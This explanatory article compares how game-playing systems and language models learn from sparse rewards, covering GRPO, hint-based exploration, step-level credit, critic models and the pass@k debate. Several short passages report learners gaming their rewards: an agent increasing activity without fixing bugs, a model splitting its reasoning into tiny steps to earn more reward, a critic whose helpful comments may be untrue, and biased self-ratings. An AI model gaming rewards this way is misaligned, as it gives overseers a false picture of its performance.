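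DeepMind also gave AlphaGo Zero some smaller advantages. The program could rotate and reflect each position to get more training data, because Go's rules are the same in every orientation. DeepMind added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, which made the program try moves it would otherwise have skipped.

Later in 2017, AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It used 800 simulations per move and no longer relied on rotations and reflections of the board. To learn chess, it played 44 million games in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. Draws scored 0, and two random players usually draw at chess, but they produce enough checkmates for learning to begin.

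This kind of curriculum depends on the game having two opposing players. When one loses, the other wins, so every decisive game gives the system a success. A robot looking for its charging dock has no opponent, so every one of its attempts can end without a success.

### What changed when MuZero learned its own model

AlphaZero used the rules to determine where each simulated move led. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, replaced them inside the search with a learned model made up of three functions:

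$$x^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, x^k = g(x^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(x^k)$$

The first function turns the observations so far into a list of numbers $x^0$. The second predicts how an action changes this list and what reward follows, and the third produces the move probabilities and the estimate of the final result. The search runs entirely on these lists of numbers, again with 800 simulations per move in board games.

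To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a stored game and feeds in the next five moves. It then compares the model's predictions at each step with the game's result and the share of search simulations that went to each move. The model doesn't have to reconstruct the board, so it can leave out anything that doesn't help with these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

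This shows that search can work without the exact rules. But MuZero played its training games in a program that enforced those rules, listed the legal moves in each real position and identified the winner. It could also play millions of games, which is rarely practical outside a simulator.

Without an opponent, the same approach did much worse. In the results Hafner and colleagues list for 200 million frames of Atari play, MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. Its model learns only from rewards, results and its own searches, so it has almost nothing to learn from until MuZero finds a reward. This can't fully explain the score, because PPO scored points in the same game without any model.

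### OpenAI Five had a shaped reward

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned from a dense reward, although people often cite it alongside AlphaGo Zero as a system that learned from winning and losing. It trained mainly through self-play, without search, and made about 20,000 decisions per game.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Christopher Berner, Greg Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists about 20 rewards, for things like gaining experience, staying healthy and destroying enemy towers. Winning was worth 5 points and each unit of gold was worth 0.006, so about 830 gold was worth as much as the win, before adjustments for the enemy's rewards and the time elapsed. A good player can earn that much gold in a few minutes.

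OpenAI also tried a reward based only on winning or losing, in a simpler version of Dota 2 with one player on each side. Learning was about ten times slower and stalled for a while. The system reached the level of a semi-professional, below OpenAI's best system for that version. So shaping wasn't strictly necessary there, at least with self-play, but it greatly reduced the experience needed.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

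Minecraft has no equally matched opponent. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to find a diamond deep underground. Mining one requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, stone tools, a furnace and iron. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at the game's 20 steps per second.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, set the even harder goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes using an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Cutting a log alone requires attacking the tree for 60 consecutive steps. A player with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

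They therefore rewarded 15 kinds of item along the way. Each of the first eight logs earned 1/8, a crafting table 1, an iron pickaxe 4, each diamond 8/3 and each diamond pickaxe 8. The discount factor was 0.999, so without the earlier rewards, a diamond pickaxe at the end of the ten minutes would have been worth only about 0.00005 at the start.

Even with all these rewards, a network that started from random weights earned almost none of them. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably, so the rewards for later items couldn't help it.

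The successful version first learned from people. Paid players recorded 1,962 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements. From these recordings, a network learned to infer a player's actions from video, which is easier than choosing them because the network can use the frames that come after each action. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of online videos with the actions it inferred, and a second network learned to imitate the players in them.

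Reinforcement learning from that starting point got as far as iron ore and furnaces, but the system never learned to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues suggest that the imitation policy smelted iron too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. Reinforcement learning succeeded after the policy was further trained to imitate videos about the early game. Over 1.3 million episodes, the system learned to make an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of attempts, find a diamond in almost 20% and make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%.

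A further test shows how human data helped exploration. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the policy close to the one learned by imitation, so when the system had no better guide, it tended to do what people do. Without this penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, and the system collected only early items such as logs and planks. It had probably forgotten later skills before it could be rewarded for them. Baker and colleagues ran each training condition only once, but the difference was large.

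Hafner and colleagues then trained the third version of Dreamer on Minecraft without human recordings. An episode lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. The agent earned 1 point the first time in an episode that it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Each heart of health it lost subtracted 0.01 points, and each heart it recovered added 0.01.

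In all ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. But by the end, the agents still found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

Hafner and colleagues describe these rewards as sparse, which is fair for a task with tens of thousands of steps, but the rewards also divide the route to the diamond into 12 stages. The agent also observed the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode, which indicated the stages it had completed. None of the reported runs rewarded only the diamond, so the experiment doesn't show whether Dreamer could have found one without the intermediate rewards.

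The controls were also easier than in VPT. A single action crafted an item, whereas VPT had to drag ingredients around a menu with the mouse. Hafner and colleagues also used a setting from earlier work so that the agent didn't have to hold the attack key for a long time, and they kept the jump key pressed for 200 milliseconds after each jump.

The effect of these changes is hard to measure, but PPO's results give some idea. With Dreamer's rewards and controls, PPO averaged a return of 5.1, which corresponds to about five of the 12 items. In VPT, a close relative of PPO starting from random weights rarely got even a log. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also differed in what the learner observed, but the easier controls probably removed much of the early exploration problem. Dreamer's algorithm also contributed, averaging a return of 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the best of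 three model-free methods. None of those three ever found a diamond.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings alone

A later version, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on 2,541 hours of the recordings OpenAI had commissioned for VPT. The policy first learned to imitate the players and then practised inside the model. It saw only the screen and used an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

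The agent learned 20 subtasks, such as mining iron ore or opening a furnace, each with its own reward. When it finally played the real game, a fixed list of 25 instructions told it which subtask to attempt next and how many times. The experiment tested several versions in 1,000 one-hour episodes each:

| Version | Made an iron pickaxe | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with instructions but no world model | 0.6% | 0.0% |
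| Imitation, with a world model but no instructions | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, with both | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, plus practice in the world model | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Imitation worked well only when the agent had both the instructions and the world model's learned representations. Practice in the model then raised the success rate for iron pickaxes by about 70%. It also produced the only diamonds, but there were just seven in 1,000 episodes, so their exact rate is uncertain.

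The agent also began practice from moments in the recordings, half of which showed a player completing one of the subtasks. It could therefore start close to a reward, as did the system that learned Montezuma's Revenge by working backwards from the end of a recording. Reinforcement learning then improved on what people had already found by exploring.

### What people bring to a new game

People don't learn new games from reward alone either. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey, Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues asked people to play a simple game in the style of Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, enemies and a key. They then made versions that worked the same way but hid familiar visual cues. In one, the ladders and spikes were no longer recognizable.

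Players finished the original in about two minutes, but needed more than 20 when the redrawn game hid most of the cues. General expectations mattered more than knowing what a particular object was. Two of the most useful were that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Hiding the objects' identities made little difference to a reinforcement learning system that started without such knowledge.

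A person can learn a game in minutes while a network needs millions of steps partly because the person starts with years of experience and the network has none.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar games for AI systems. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press a few buttons, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player gets a new image after each action, but the only sign of success is that the level ends and the next one begins. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable items such as keys, so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, space, physics and purposeful behaviour.

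Success in the benchmark is too rare for random exploration to find, because the designers required that a million steps of random play not complete any level except the first, which serves as a tutorial. Yet at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it without any training.

The score for each level depends on the number of actions a good human player needs, divided by the number the system needs. This ratio is squared, so a system that takes 100 actions to finish a level that takes the person 10 scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and the official test stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the typical person.

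When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. With another harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%.

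TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports that compared the 99.9% with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%, because the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had used the standard harness. Astra scored 96.7% with the other harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI had already tripled its scores with similar changes to memory, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Memory lets a model learn from failed actions, as record-keeping did on the combination lock.

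ARC Prize also observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, which it wrote in its own shorthand. These rules are a world model that Astra built during a single attempt, mostly from observations without reward.

However, this isn't learning from reward alone. Astra's weights stay fixed during the test, so completing a level doesn't train the network. Its skill at exploring and inferring rules comes from earlier training, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as combining pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. A test of learning from reward alone would have to start with random weights and update them only when a level ended. A learner like REINFORCE would then almost never get an update after the tutorial.

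It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from training on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that models had been trained on tasks from the benchmark's earlier versions. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct numbers for the colours in those tasks, although its instructions hadn't said which number stood for which colour. Most of the new benchmark's games are private and designed to differ from the public ones, but a company could still train a model on imitations. Either way, the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is evidence of what pretrained systems can now do with very little feedback.

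### The training runs compared

Only the board-game systems in the table learned from a single reward at the end of each episode, and all of those used self-play. The table lists what each system had, but only the experiments that removed something indicate how much it mattered.

| System | Reward | Rules or simulator | Search | Human data | Curriculum | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
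| AlphaGo Zero | Win or loss | Exact rules, in play and in search | 1,600 simulations per move | None | Self-play | 4.9 million games |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Win, draw or loss | Exact rules, in play and in search | 800 simulations per move | None | Self-play | 44 million games |
| MuZero (board games) | Win, draw or loss | Exact rules in play, learned model in search | 800 simulations per move | None | Self-play | 1 million training updates |
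| OpenAI Five | Winning plus about 20 shaped rewards | The game itself | None | None for training | Self-play | About 45,000 years of play |
| VPT | 15 kinds of item | The game itself | None | About 70,000 hours of online video, plus 1,962 hours of recordings | Rewards for successive items | 1.3 million episodes (about 194,000 hours) |
| DreamerV3 | 12 items, once each per episode | The game with easier controls, plus a learned model | None | None | Rewards for successive items | 100 million steps (about 1,400 hours) |
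| Dreamer 4 | 20 subtasks | Learned model only | None | 2,541 hours of recordings | Subtasks and a list of instructions | No play in the real game during training |

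## Why can a language model learn from a single pass or fail mark?

Like VPT, the system that learned to make diamond pickaxes, language models first learn to imitate people and then train on reward. Their reward is often much sparser than VPT's, which was given for 15 kinds of item, because they get only one mark for the final answer.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that make writing convenient as a decision problem. A token's only effect is to extend the text, so a model that only writes has no unknown environment to learn about. Researchers also usually set the discount factor to 1, so a mark at the end of a long answer counts in full for the first token. But neither feature helps the model find a correct answer in the first place, and it depends on pretraining for that.

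### What the base model can already do

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known example of a language model that learned to reason from pass-or-fail marks. DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The "Zero" in the name means that DeepSeek skipped the usual intermediate stage, in which a model imitates worked examples. A program compared the model's final answer with the correct one, or ran tests on its code. The model also earned a reward for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began, but neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

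DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, according to the first report, or to 77.9%, according to a later account in *Nature*. It scored 86.7% when it answered each question 64 times and only its most common answer counted.

The starting score is as important as the final one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in a thousand tries. A network with random weights would do worse, because it would have to write a number in the right place by accident. The base model was already right 15.6% of the time. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each training problem, and at that success rate at least one of the 16 would be correct 93% of the time.

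In the combination lock, improving one step hardly affected the expected return until the learner was already likely to get the other steps right. Pretraining puts a language model in roughly that position, so improving one step can noticeably raise its chance of a pass mark.

AlphaGo Zero learned without pretraining, using the exact rules of Go, search, and an opponent of equal strength. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had none of these, but its base model had already learned from a large part of what people have written about mathematics and programming.

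The result also depends on the base model. DeepSeek applied large-scale reward training directly to a smaller base model, Qwen-32B, which reached 47.0% on the same exam. The two models differ in pretraining data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

### How group-relative policy optimization works

PPO compares each return with the prediction of a second network, the critic, which for a language model can be as large as the model itself. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024. It needs no critic because it compares the returns of several answers to the same problem.

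For each problem, the model writes $n$ answers, and a program gives each one a reward $R_i$. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)+\epsilon}$$

The standard deviation in the denominator measures how much the rewards in the group vary, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative advantage. As in PPO, a limit on the size of each change keeps the new policy close to the one that generated the answers.

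Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the others get −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives more weight to rare successes. Some versions of the algorithm leave this division out.

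All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so GRPO, like REINFORCE, also reinforces any pointless detours in a correct answer.

If all eight answers in a group fail, every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update even though the model still has to learn to solve it. The same happens if all eight pass, but this matters less because the model can already solve the problem.

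If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ answers is correct is $1-(1-p)^n$. With eight answers, this chance is 7.7% at a success rate of 1%, and 0.8% at a success rate of 0.1%. Writing more answers helps, but it soon takes a lot of compute. A 50% chance of at least one correct answer requires 69 answers at a success rate of 1%, and 693 at 0.1%.

### How often training stalls

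All-fail groups are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 4 billion parameters 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and it found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems. To save computation, many training systems automatically discard problems that the model fails on every attempt, so it never learns from them.

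Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, measured the problem on 200 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using groups of four answers. Over the whole run, 83% of individual answers scored zero, and 74% of groups gave no signal because all their rewards were equal. The model earned no reward for roughly the first 600 steps.

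If every answer had been 17% likely to succeed, only about 47% of groups would have contained no successes. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in certain tasks or later in training. Because an average success rate doesn't show this concentration, it can make a training set look more useful than it is.

On longer tasks, a training run can stay stable for a long time without the model learning anything. The handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in software projects. The average reward was about 0.20 at step 16 and 0.18 at step 146. Only about 5% of attempts passed even one test, which is easier than fixing the bug.

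Verma had already added rewards for actions such as running commands, editing files and producing a patch. These kept groups of failed attempts from all receiving the same score. But they rewarded activity itself, and the model became more active without fixing more bugs.

Verma concludes that full-repository bugs were too hard for this model with this reward and so few tasks. That doesn't establish a minimum model size for learning. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with ordinary GRPO on 3,200 software tasks, after it had imitated some successful runs by a larger model. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, rose from 11.2% to 15.9%.

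The same training raised Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of nearly the same size, from 53.2% to 58.4%. Reward training added about five points in each case, but the two models were already 42 points apart because of their earlier training.

### Why more randomness doesn't find the missing answers

When every attempt in a group fails, the obvious response is to make the model explore more. Qu and colleagues tested this on 256 mathematics problems that their model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each.

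They first added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. The text became increasingly random, but the model didn't solve more of the problems. They then allowed larger updates towards rare successes, with much the same result. An entropy bonus varies individual tokens, and random changes to tokens rarely produce the different idea that a hard problem usually requires.

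They also tried rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts, an objective based on pass@k, but the model could then solve fewer hard problems. If every attempt fails, this reward is as uninformative as the ordinary one. If any attempt succeeds, the failed attempts also get some of the credit, which weakens the signal.

Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems to the training set hindered learning on hard ones. Training on the hard problems alone raised the average success rate on them from 0.6% to 13.6%. With 256 easier problems added, the rate reached 8.2%, and with about 1,000 it reached 2.2%. They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reward training to keep improving performance on problems where the learner already gets reward, at the expense of the others. In a small test with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem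 slowed learning on the hard one, but a closely related one sped it up slightly.

Training on hard problems alone improved the model even though it had failed each of them 128 times, because a success rate above zero can still be too low to produce a success in 128 attempts. At an average success rate of 0.6%, eight attempts at each of 256 problems produce about a dozen successes. Ordinary GRPO can learn from these, although most of its groups contain no successes and so provide no learning signal.

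### Hints from a human solution

*POPE*, short for privileged on-policy exploration, makes success more likely by giving the model the beginning of a human solution. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues look for the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening that covers less than a quarter of the solution. They tell the model to study the opening and continue from it. Half of the training examples include the opening, and the rest present only the original problem.

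The model trains only on what it writes after the human text. This resembles starting a game of Montezuma's Revenge partway through a recording of a person playing.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | New contest problems, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
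| Hard problems and 1,000 easier ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard problems with hints and 1,000 easier ones | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

The model trained on the hard problems in this table and solved them without hints when tested, so some of the improvement there could come from remembering answers. The last column is a better test because it uses problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament that weren't in the training set. Hints raised the score there by about 7 points without the easier problems and by about 3 with them.

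Qu and colleagues propose that practice with a hint helps even when the hint is gone because the model often restates and checks earlier steps, including the opening, as it reasons. They think this teaches it to succeed from points it could also reach by itself. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing any part of the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them, as the explanation predicts.

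Imitating complete human solutions made the model worse than it had been before training on the contest problems. Human solutions are much terser than the model's own reasoning, and copying them disrupted the habits that made it successful. Human knowledge was useful as a starting point for exploration, but both approaches require someone to have already solved each hard problem.

### Credit for the steps before the first mistake

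*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers from a training run and estimated that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through. GRPO makes these correct steps less likely along with everything after them, or gives them no training signal if every answer in the group fails.

The method uses a separate model to score each step of a solution, and counts the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. The text before that step earns a reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a correct answer, and the text from that step onward earns nothing. The learner therefore gets a gradient even from a group of solutions that all fail.

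Liu and colleagues prove that this can make an enormous difference. They consider a tree of reasoning steps with $H$ levels and very few correct paths. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected number of samples that standard policy optimization needs to get close to the best policy is

$$\mathbb{E}[N_{\text{sparse}}] \gtrsim \frac{2^H}{H}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[N_{\text{prefix}}] \lesssim H$$

With 20 levels, these are about 52,000 and 20, and with 40 levels, about 27 billion and 40. The second number stays small because the learner can find one step at a time, as in the combination lock with a reward for every correct step. The theorem assumes that information about which steps are correct is already available, and the whole saving comes from that information.

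In practice, the gains over GRPO were 1.4 to 1.9 points for each of three models, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks. The theorem describes problems that a learner almost never solves, but ordinary training sets also contain many that it sometimes solves, and GRPO already works on those. The error detector is also imperfect. On a benchmark with human labels, it identified the first error exactly in 63% of wrong solutions and placed it too late in 7%, where the method would have rewarded a mistake.

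The learner also exploited the reward by dividing its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more of the text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by leaving the last part of the correct prefix unrewarded.

How the learner uses the detector matters too. When the detector's average score was mixed into the final reward instead, all three models did worse than with GRPO.

They also tested whether correct beginnings could help the model solve problems it had failed. Of 30 AIME problems from 2025, the model failed eight in all 32 full attempts but solved them when it continued from one of its own correct beginnings. It solved one other problem only in full attempts. However, each problem could have up to 32 such beginnings, with 32 continuations from each, so the model may have had far more attempts at the eight problems when it started from correct beginnings.

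### Feedback in words

A sentence can carry much more information than a pass or fail mark. Singh and colleagues use two language models, an actor and a critic. The actor answers a problem, the critic explains what to fix, and the actor tries again. If the second answer is correct, both models receive the reward. The critic therefore learns to write comments that help this particular actor, and those comments may not be true.

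On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained actor scored 26.2%, and GRPO raised its score to 36.6%. Comments from a critic without such training raised the score to 39.6%, and an actor and critic trained together reached 46.6%. Part of the pair's lead could come from extra computation, because it has twice as many parameters and writes two answers. The pair also beat a single model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 41.4% after GRPO, but that model answered only once.

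The critic receives only the problem and the first answer, not a human solution, so its comments draw only on what it learned from pretraining and from the rewards. If all the second answers in a group fail, neither model learns anything from that group. The method makes such groups less common but doesn't help when they still occur.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, use a single model both to play text-based games and to judge its own play. In one game, for example, it has to find ingredients in a house and cook a meal. After each attempt, the model looks back over everything that happened and marks each of its actions as useful or not. These marks become rewards, so picking up a knife can earn credit even if the knife isn't needed until later.

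But the model's judgements were biased. It rated 81% of its checks on what it was carrying as good, and when these judgements were used as rewards without correction, such checks grew to 24% of all its actions. Yao and colleagues corrected for this by also rewarding the model when its judgement of an attempt agreed with the game's actual score. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate in unfamiliar versions of the cooking game was 24.5% with ordinary reward training, 25.6% with uncorrected self-judgement and 28.9% with the correction. The method needs neither a stronger model nor human solutions, and its gains were correspondingly modest.

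### Help in the middle of a failed run

A software agent may take dozens of turns to read files, edit them and run tests. Showing it a stronger model's complete solutions is expensive, and most of each solution covers things the agent can already do. Hou and colleagues therefore use the stronger model only at the point where its help might make a difference.

When all eight attempts at a task fail, SPLICE, a method from Hou and colleagues, picks one at random. A model with 122 billion parameters reads the attempt and the test results, chooses a turn to resume from, and writes three short continuations, called options. The learner then tries to finish the task three times from the end of each option. An option's value is the share of these tries that succeed. The learner trains to imitate the options with a positive value, giving more weight to those with higher values.

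One task was to fix a division-by-zero error in a Python library that saves arrays of data. The learner had changed the size of the saved blocks, which fixed the reported example but left the underlying fault. The larger model returned to the point before the first edit and wrote three options. The learner tried the repair three times from each option and succeeded zero, one and three times, respectively. The method dropped the first option and gave the other two weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

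SPLICE raised the smaller learner's score on SWE-bench Verified to 25.7%, compared with 15.9% for GRPO. On training tasks it had initially failed, that learner later succeeded 18.9% of the time, compared with 8.1% for GRPO. The stronger learner's benchmark score rose from 58.4% to 61.2%.

The larger model supplied much of this improvement. Imitating its successful runs, with no reward training, took the smaller learner to 21.5%. Checking whether the learner could use each option also mattered, since imitating a single unchecked option gave 21.2%. But only 31% of the larger model's interventions led to any success, so the learner still learned nothing from the other all-fail groups.

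Verma recommends replacing the reward with a stronger model's judgement of every token the learner writes. This provides a signal even if the learner always fails, but the stronger model must be able to do the task. Verma tried the method only on easy mathematics problems, where it made no clear difference, so it has not yet been shown to help with repairing software.

### How rare can a good answer be?

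The probability that a base model gives to good answers is called its coverage. Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse how much a learner can achieve with good or bad coverage. For a question $x$, coverage can be measured by comparing the base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ with a good policy $\pi^\star$:

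$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\,|\,x)}\right]$$

$C$ is how many times more likely the good policy is to write an answer $y$ than the base model is, averaged over the good policy's answers. A low $C$ means good coverage. $C$ resembles the distribution mismatch coefficient used to analyze policy gradients, but compares answers instead of states.

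For pass-or-fail marks, suppose the base model is right with probability $p$, and the good policy writes the same correct answers in the same proportions but never writes a wrong one. Each correct answer is then $1/p$ times more likely under the good policy, so $C = 1/p$. A success rate of 15.6% gives a $C$ of about 6, and a rate of 0.1% gives 1,000. For random play on the combination lock, $C$ is about 1.1 × 10¹².

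Foster and colleagues distinguish between the data needed for learning, meaning how many answers someone has to mark, and the computation needed, which includes how many answers the model has to write. They show that learning from little data doesn't require good coverage. But in the worst case, any algorithm that can use the base model only by sampling from it needs computation that grows at least in proportion to $C$.

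A learner can need only a few marks to work out what makes an answer good, yet need many attempts to produce one. Suppose an answer's reward depends on ten known features, and only their weights are unknown. A few dozen marked answers could be enough to estimate the weights. But if the base model writes a good answer once in a billion attempts, the learner may still need about a billion attempts to get one.

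Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses this difference. It has the base model write many answers, selects a small, varied set whose features represent the rest, and gets marks only for those. It needs close to the minimum data, and its computation is manageable whenever coverage is good. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method that only adjusts the model's parameters can match this guarantee in a reasonable time on every task. Matching it requires some computation to choose among answers when the model is used. GRPO only adjusts parameters, but the theorem covers a simplified model in which fixed features of an answer determine its probability, not the large networks that GRPO trains.

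This measure makes the successes of reward training look less mysterious. According to DeepSeek's account in *Nature*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems at every step, for 10,400 steps. The total of about 5.3 million answers is plenty for problems that the base model solves once in ten or even once in a thousand attempts. It is far too few for a problem that the model solves once in a trillion attempts, unless training on other problems raises the chance first. The theory allows such transfer, because its lower bound concerns the worst case and real problems share ideas. But the interference between easy and hard problems shows that transfer isn't guaranteed.

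Coverage can also improve if the learner works on smaller pieces, because a single step is much easier to guess than a whole answer. Foster and colleagues show that, under extra assumptions about what the model can represent, the computation needed to explore step by step depends on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. To benefit, the learner must be able to tell a promising partial answer from a bad one before the final mark arrives. The error detector provides that ability from outside, and so do the tests of each option in SPLICE. A hint instead changes the question to one that the base model already covers. None of this settles whether a rare answer that training makes common counts as a new ability.

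## Does reward training teach a language model new abilities?

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of integral once in a thousand attempts before reward training and nine times in ten afterward. Many people would call that a new ability, although the model could already find the solution. Training can also make a model more reliable at individual steps, so that it completes long problems where it used to make a mistake. Or it could teach the model a method it would never have tried before.

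Some researchers think that reward training mostly makes a model's rare solutions common, an effect they call sharpening. Others argue that it also combines skills in new ways, or produces methods that the base model lacked. The dispute was still open in 2026, partly because the usual test can't tell these cases apart.

### Base models catch up with more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reward training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If training taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should score higher than its base model however many attempts both get.

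For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to the AIME. They also tested programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The advantage of training disappeared much sooner in *ProxyThinker* (2025), where a reward-trained model that answers questions about images beat its base model only up to four attempts.

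Yue and colleagues then compared which problems each model solved. With up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

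By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every value of k tested.

The claim that base models always overtake is too strong, though, even on the evidence from Yue and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms and tested it on 821 new mathematics problems. These are some of the results:

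| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Early in training, the models were roughly level at 256 attempts, since differences of under a point mean little with this many problems. On the MATH500 benchmark, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model. The loss became clear only as GRPO training continued. These results are better evidence that reward training made almost no additional problems solvable than that it always makes some unsolvable.

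### Why pass@k can't settle the question

If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected score on a test of $N$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Yue and colleagues found that base models can overtake trained ones when both get more attempts at each problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain that training makes success on some problems nearly certain and success on others less likely. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, these rates are 90% and zero, so the average score on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But if a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the base model overtakes the trained one at 14 attempts and then approaches 100%, while the trained model stays at 50%.

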